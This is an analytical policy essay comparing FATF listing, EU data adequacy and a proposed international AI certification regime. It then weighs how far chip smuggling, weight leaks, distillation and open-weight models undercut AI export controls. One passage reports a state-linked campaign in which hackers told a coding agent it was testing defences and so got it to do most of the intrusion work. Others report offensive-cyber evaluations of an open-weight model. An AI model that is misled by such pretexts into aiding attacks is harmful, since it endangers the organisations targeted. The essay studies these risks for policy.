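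A country on the FATF grey list knows which reforms it must complete to be removed. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes a typical case. FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, and the government agreed to a plan for better bank supervision, more prosecutions and easier access to information on who owns companies. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and authorised a visit to check that the reforms were working. It removed the country from the list in October. The UAE also spent about two years on the list, until February 2024. When the US upgraded the UAE in its country groups in 2026, there was no comparable public checklist.

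FATF cannot fine anyone and does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, but grey-listing may still make banks and investors more cautious. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This effect is large, but it is difficult to separate from the effects of listed countries' other troubles. In an earlier study of blacklisting, Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no consistent fall in international bank flows.

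There is better evidence that the lists change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing was associated with significantly more compliance with FATF's rules on terrorist financing, which she attributes largely to pressure from financial markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) cites FATF figures showing that the share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It adds that trends in money laundering itself are inherently hard to measure.

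Enforcement has improved less than legislation, at least in the poorest countries. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had been rated low for effectiveness (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Under a similar system for AI, many countries could pass a model law without having anyone to apply it.

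FATF also assesses its founders. The Tribune reports that the October meeting approved an evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December. A country's power still matters when members decide on penalties. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

### Europe's judgement of American law

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions by deciding that a country's protection is "adequate". The Commission considers the country's respect for the rule of law and human rights, its security agencies' access to data, and whether it has an independent regulator. The national data protection authorities, acting together as the European Data Protection Board, give an opinion, and member states vote.

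Since 2015, the EU's highest court has tested whether a foreign country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which doesn't require identical laws (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*). This test is more relevant to the fear that a government will turn AI on its people than those of CoCom, the nuclear suppliers or FATF, because it covers what police and intelligence agencies may do with private information.

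Formal decisions can be fairly quick. Kanstinger (2026), in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, reports that the European Commission opened Brazil's procedure in September 2025 and approved the country in January 2026. Brazil had already modelled much of its law on the EU's. The Commission can also set an expiry date, as it did for Britain. It lists a technical extension of the British decisions in June 2025 and their renewal that December.

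The Commission has been less successful in judging the United States. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both times the court objected to American surveillance and to how little Europeans could do about it in American courts.

Safe Harbor lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four. With the third arrangement, in force since July 2023, the European Commission has treated participating American companies as safe recipients for about 22 and a half years in total. For 19 of those years, it relied on decisions that the EU's Court of Justice later annulled. The court could stop new transfers under those decisions, but it could not undo the access American intelligence agencies had already had to the data. Similarly, withdrawing a country's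 trusted status could stop new transfers of model weights but could not undo access already gained.

The current arrangement has been under strain since 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The agency enforces companies' privacy promises, and the EU decision explicitly relied on legal limits to the president's power to remove its members. In a letter headed *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the arrangement.

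Nearly five months after the ruling, the Commission was still assessing it. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that officials on both sides saw no threat to the arrangement, which covered more than 3,700 organisations. An American official said the agency could still enforce companies' promises. That is true, but it doesn't make the agency independent of the president. Because so much trade is at stake, the Commission has a strong reason to try to preserve the arrangement.

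Courts may act if the Commission does not. The French politician Philippe Latombe lost a challenge to the arrangement in September 2025 and has appealed to the EU's highest court. Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements, is preparing another challenge. American officials have long complained of a European double standard, since the EU treaties leave national security largely to the member states. Their complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it does not show that European data is safe in the United States.

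### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose a certification system for AI based on FATF and the international bodies for aviation and shipping. It would work in four steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators, help other countries to do the same, and agree on minimum safety standards.
2. They create an International AI Organization to develop the standards and audit governments.
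3. The organisation certifies a country if it has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

The organisation would certify countries, and each government would license its own companies. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a developer would need a licence to build or deploy a model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 diffusion rule. Companies that train large models would themselves need a licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A small country without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

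Trade would give governments a reason to join. Certified countries could refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified ones. A country would probably need certification to receive these exports, but certification wouldn't guarantee them, so the United States could still refuse a certified rival. Certified countries would also ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified places. An uncertified country would then struggle both to build advanced AI and to sell what it made.

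Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making bans on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. A government that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then risk its own access to chips. They admit that this could make the system fragile, because the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

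Aviation already has a version of this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can ban airlines from those that don't. Officials can easily tell which country regulates an aeroplane, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an accounting program contains code written by an uncertified model, especially if the model's weights are free to download. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export ban on chips therefore looks much more practical than the import ban.

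**Capture by powerful states**

The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Similar seats might persuade the United States and China to join an AI organisation, but would also let them write standards that suited their own companies. Trager and colleagues also want other countries and civil society on the board, but this would help only if they could outvote the leading states.

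Powerful states could also use inspections to steal secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by having national regulators inspect their own companies and an international body audit the regulators. But other countries would then have to rely on American and Chinese regulators' accounts of their own developers.

Assessing countries is slow. Côte d'Ivoire took two years to leave FATF's grey list, and developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time. This delay would matter less for certification than for a review of each model, because the auditors would be judging whether a regulator can keep up with new models. They would still be too slow to catch a government that took control of its regulator between audits.

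A government could pass its certification audit and then give a model to its intelligence service. The proposal does little to address this, partly because it covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence, which they expect to be harder to govern.

An auditor might not even find the rules that apply to such systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from the absence of one. If the organisation learned of cheating, it could withdraw certification and cut off future chip supplies, but it couldn't recover any weights.

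The certification standards outlined cover safe development, security and competent regulation, but not other grounds for trust such as elections or alliances, so a well-run autocracy could qualify.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety in November 2023, but no such organisation has followed. Harack (2024) presented the idea again that March in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, and a review of proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), cites it. Pax Silica has attracted more governments, but they join by signing a declaration rather than passing an audit.

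### Political lists and published criteria

The table compares the systems that have actually operated.

| System | Could a country read the test in advance? | Example of speed | Who could challenge a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Only in part, since exceptions were political | About two months to agree on favouring China | Members |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, but members waived it for India | About three years from the US-India agreement to the exemption | Members |
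| FATF | Yes | Two years for Côte d'Ivoire to leave the grey list | The assessed country, before the plenary decides |
| EU data adequacy | Yes | Four months for Brazil's formal procedure | People in the EU, through the courts |

Political decisions are faster than published criteria when the important governments agree, as CoCom's members did after the invasion of Afghanistan, but they can be just as slow when those governments disagree. Criteria take time to apply, though Brazil's case suggests that a well-prepared country can get an answer quickly. The greater weakness of criteria is that assessors may not want to downgrade a country even when their findings support it. The US Supreme Court's ruling took only a day to change one of the facts behind the EU's decision, but the Commission kept the decision in force.

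Criteria make inconsistency easier to notice, even if they don't prevent it. Anyone could see that the nuclear suppliers had broken their own rule for India, but nobody outside Washington could check the diffusion rule's list in this way. Criteria also make a system more legitimate if its founders have to meet them. FATF does better on this than the EU, which has more freedom to judge American surveillance than its own members' surveillance.

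Most appeals have challenged decisions to trust a country. Latombe and Schrems, for example, went to court because they thought the EU trusted the United States too much. A country that the Commission declines to assess has no equally effective way to argue that the EU trusts it too little. An export system for AI would need to allow both kinds of challenge, so that a company in Lisbon could contest its exclusion and a dissident in Abu Dhabi could contest her government's approval.

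No audit can settle whether a country will remain an ally, so governments will probably keep some political discretion whatever criteria they publish. They could limit the damage by saying openly whether they refused a country for strategic reasons or because it failed a test. A country that failed on security could then fix its data centres, and one refused for strategic reasons would not waste years on reforms that wouldn't change the decision.

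## Do country restrictions keep capability out of excluded states?

Sorting countries helps only if the excluded ones cannot get the same capability elsewhere. Smugglers can bring them chips, spies can steal weights, middlemen can open accounts for them, and their developers can train models on the outputs of better ones. Excluded states can also legally download open-weight models that are a few months behind the best closed-weight ones. Country restrictions therefore delay access to capability more than they prevent it, and how much a delay matters depends on what the excluded state wants to do.

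### How much gets through?

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says Chinese developers use smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation to build their models. Smuggling is hard to measure because smugglers have reason to hide it. In a 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

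If all 140,000 smuggled chips were Nvidia H100s in a single cluster, they could reach the 2025 diffusion rule's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Even 10,000 could reach it in less than ten months. Smuggled chips probably end up scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for training. They can still run models, and 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies of a one-terabyte model.

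The Institute for Progress forecasts that chips rented abroad will provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, but the November rule may make that estimate too high.

There is no good public estimate of how often model weights are stolen. Two known leaks came through recipients the developer had approved. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither was a frontier model, and a spy agency that stole a frontier model would be unlikely to publish it.

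Users in excluded states also get access to hosted models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent to target about 30 organisations, although Anthropic did not serve China. They told the model that it was testing defences, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and all the evidence comes from Anthropic.

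R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. In the 2025 campaign, the restriction only determined who could use it easily. An intelligence service will disguise itself to get access, but a doctor in the same country probably won't.

Distillation takes many more queries. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it reported in February 2026, or nearly 700 per account. The figures come from its own records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July.

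It is harder to tell how much distillation helped. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says it clearly explains part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. K3 is unusually large for an open-weight model, and its preliminary score on one general index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. One possible reason is that a rival cannot copy answers that the original model refuses to give.

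### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open-weight and closed-weight models is easier to measure than leakage. It also partly reflects leakage, because smuggled chips and copied answers can help Chinese developers build the models they publish.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* averages daily estimates of the lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the research group took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. An earlier Epoch AI calculation gave three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found a similar gap of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open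 models.

In a newer estimate, summarised by Head Topics, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each open-weight model, on the day its weights came out, with the closed-weight models that had already reached its score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of 93 days for the same model. The figures are consistent, because 29 more days had passed by 3 December without a better open-weight model. On another index, K3.1 Pro was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed-weight models.

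These estimates may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. They compare publicly available models, but developers may have better ones in-house. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, warns that an average can hide a large weakness in one area.

In hacking, leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks with many steps. The results contradict *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), which said in March that open models had reached frontier performance.

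AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. The table gives the main results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 known flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
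| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms.

K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 65% of the time would need three. The extra attempts would mostly just take more time and money if nobody were watching the network, but defenders would probably notice 21 failures. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise finds that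 K3 is limited more by unreliability over long operations than by gaps in basic hacking knowledge.

The July assessment covers K3, which Moonshot has since replaced with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that the new model is K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above K3's 33%.

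### Why a few months matter more for hacking than for surveillance

A few months can determine whether an attacker finds a software flaw before its maker fixes it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed-weight models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The head start helps only defenders who use it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers with an older model can also look for organisations that have not installed old fixes. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords.

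Restrictions can even weaken defenders. When the United States withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, allied defenders lost access to them, while hostile governments could still use open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country can be left without the best models for its own protection while facing attackers whose models are almost as good.

A model used for surveillance only has to be good enough for the task. The Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which argues that a model's practical usefulness depends on passing a threshold of this kind. RedMonk thinks open-weight models passed it between April and July 2026. Its analysis was about ordinary business work, but sorting messages by political opinion is probably no harder than much of that work.

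Suppose a government wants to screen the messages of 100 million people, each of whom sends 50 short messages a day. At 20 word fragments per message, that is 100 billion fragments a day. A model that uses 30 billion weights for each fragment, with two operations per weight, would need 6 × 10^21 operations a day. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so fewer than 200 could process all the messages. Collecting the messages and acting on the results would be harder than obtaining the chips.

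A four-month delay matters little for a tool that a security service will use for years. It is less than 7% of a five-year period. The case for exclusion is stronger if a future model can do something that current ones cannot, such as replace the officials a dictator depends on. Even then, the delay would have to last long enough for citizens or other governments to respond.

Restrictions on selling models do not stop an excluded state from building its own. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army. Withholding American models would not prevent that, which would be a reason to control chips.

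### Where can controls still work after publication?

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something users need that only a few suppliers can provide.

Chip controls can limit mass use of a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but they can hardly limit its use by a single intelligence service. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and its developer recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a minimal installation needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300s, and more for heavy use.

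Companies that host open-weight models might also be able to enforce country restrictions. In July 2026, a group of American start-ups wrote to US officials that most users reach the largest open models through such companies, which can verify customers and keep records. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the letter as evidence that having the weights is not enough. But a Chinese or Russian hosting company has no reason to enforce American rules.

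The hardware chokepoint may also weaken. The newsletter aicentral reports in *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) trained its 744-billion-weight GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. But China still has a serious shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite leading Chinese AI founders who say the shortage leaves the country roughly two years behind.

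That delay is much longer than the gap between published models. Chinese developers seem to have made up for some of the shortage with efficient designs, distillation and rented chips. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may delay rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep easily copied software from foreigners. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed as academics published the methods, programmers shared the software and the industry pressed for change. The government had largely dismantled them by 2000.

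The controls also made the American products sold abroad worse. Companies could export web browsers with 40-bit encryption keys, while customers at home could have 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on idle computers. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to want stronger encryption, which programmers outside the United States were able to write.

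Export controls on hosted frontier models can work in a way that the earlier controls on encryption software could not. An encryption program fit on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary computer without contacting its maker. A foreign programmer cannot copy a hosted model or rebuild it from a textbook, and the provider can cut off a customer. However, customers in excluded states may still get access by using false identities.

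Published weights resemble encryption software, apart from the hardware they need. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes this comparison to argue against an American ban on Chinese open models, and recommends regulating what people do with software instead. But Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even a restriction that eventually fails can shut a country out for months or years while models are improving quickly.

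### What can sovereign AI provide?

Governments that fear being cut off have begun investing in "sovereign AI", meaning AI capability under their own control. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost none of them can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that other forms of control cost much less than training frontier models.

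| What a state could have | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Its own computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A model adapted to its languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
| Experts who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| A single frontier training run in 2027 | More than $1 billion |

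The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continued, and a frontier run cost $1 billion in 2027, one in 2030 would cost nearly $14 billion. A government that caught up once would have to keep spending more to stay level.

Britain has strong researchers and one of the best public testing institutes, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can run good models for its own hospitals and ministries, but it could not stop its users from losing access to Fable 5.

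Many sovereign projects also depend on the countries they are meant to guard against. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, usually American. A national data centre built on American chips protects a country from a cancelled account but not from a refusal to supply the next chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that essential services use two suppliers from different countries and keep an open-weight model in reserve. The state should store the weights itself, own enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching over. It should also negotiate for published criteria and advance consultation before a supplier restricts access. They add that a poor country would gain more security from fixing basic weaknesses in its computers than from training a model.

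They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. Most countries cannot build their own frontier AI, so an open-weight model is the nearest substitute.

### Do restrictions push countries towards Chinese models?

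Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, American restrictions might drive other countries to China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that countries in the middle tier of the 2025 rule would turn to open models to avoid its limits. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers only sends their demand to competitors.

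Some events after 12 June fit this claim. The legal site Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promoted it as working across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana also advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats all three announcements as responses to the order, but developers can hardly have planned and built these models in a few days, so the order more likely affected their release dates and advertising.

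Even close American partners had already begun moving to Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, partly funded by the Japanese government and released in March, is built on DeepSeek's V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Japan had been in the top tier of the diffusion rule, so exclusion cannot explain its choice.

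Usage figures also support this. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* puts the share at close to 60% and says it had nearly tripled since January. The share must therefore have been about 20% in January, five months before the order, which was more than four times its level a year earlier.

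American companies have also switched to Chinese models, although their own government was not trying to keep American models from them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The three companies chose Chinese models for price and flexibility as well as performance. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* identifies price as the main attraction.

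OpenRouter is an imperfect guide to the whole market. It misses companies that run models on their own computers, whose inclusion would raise the Chinese share, and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose inclusion would lower it. Cheap models also account for a larger share of text than of revenue. Tom's Hardware cites a finding that closed-weight providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

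Governments have mostly avoided choosing a side. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the United States expanded Pax Silica, its supply-chain partnership, while the industry was still dealing with the June order. Three weeks later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Singapore, for instance, belongs to Pax Silica and is considering joining the Chinese organization.

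The order still seems to have damaged trust. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that foreign reactions focused more on an American "kill switch" than on the danger of the models. CNAS (2026) had described the same fear in April, so the order confirmed an existing suspicion. Restrictions probably add to a shift that began because of price, and they probably most affect governments choosing systems they cannot do without.

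China may be no more dependable. In July its commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS treats October's draft export controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now. A government that has stored a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but it would probably still need China or the United States for a better model.
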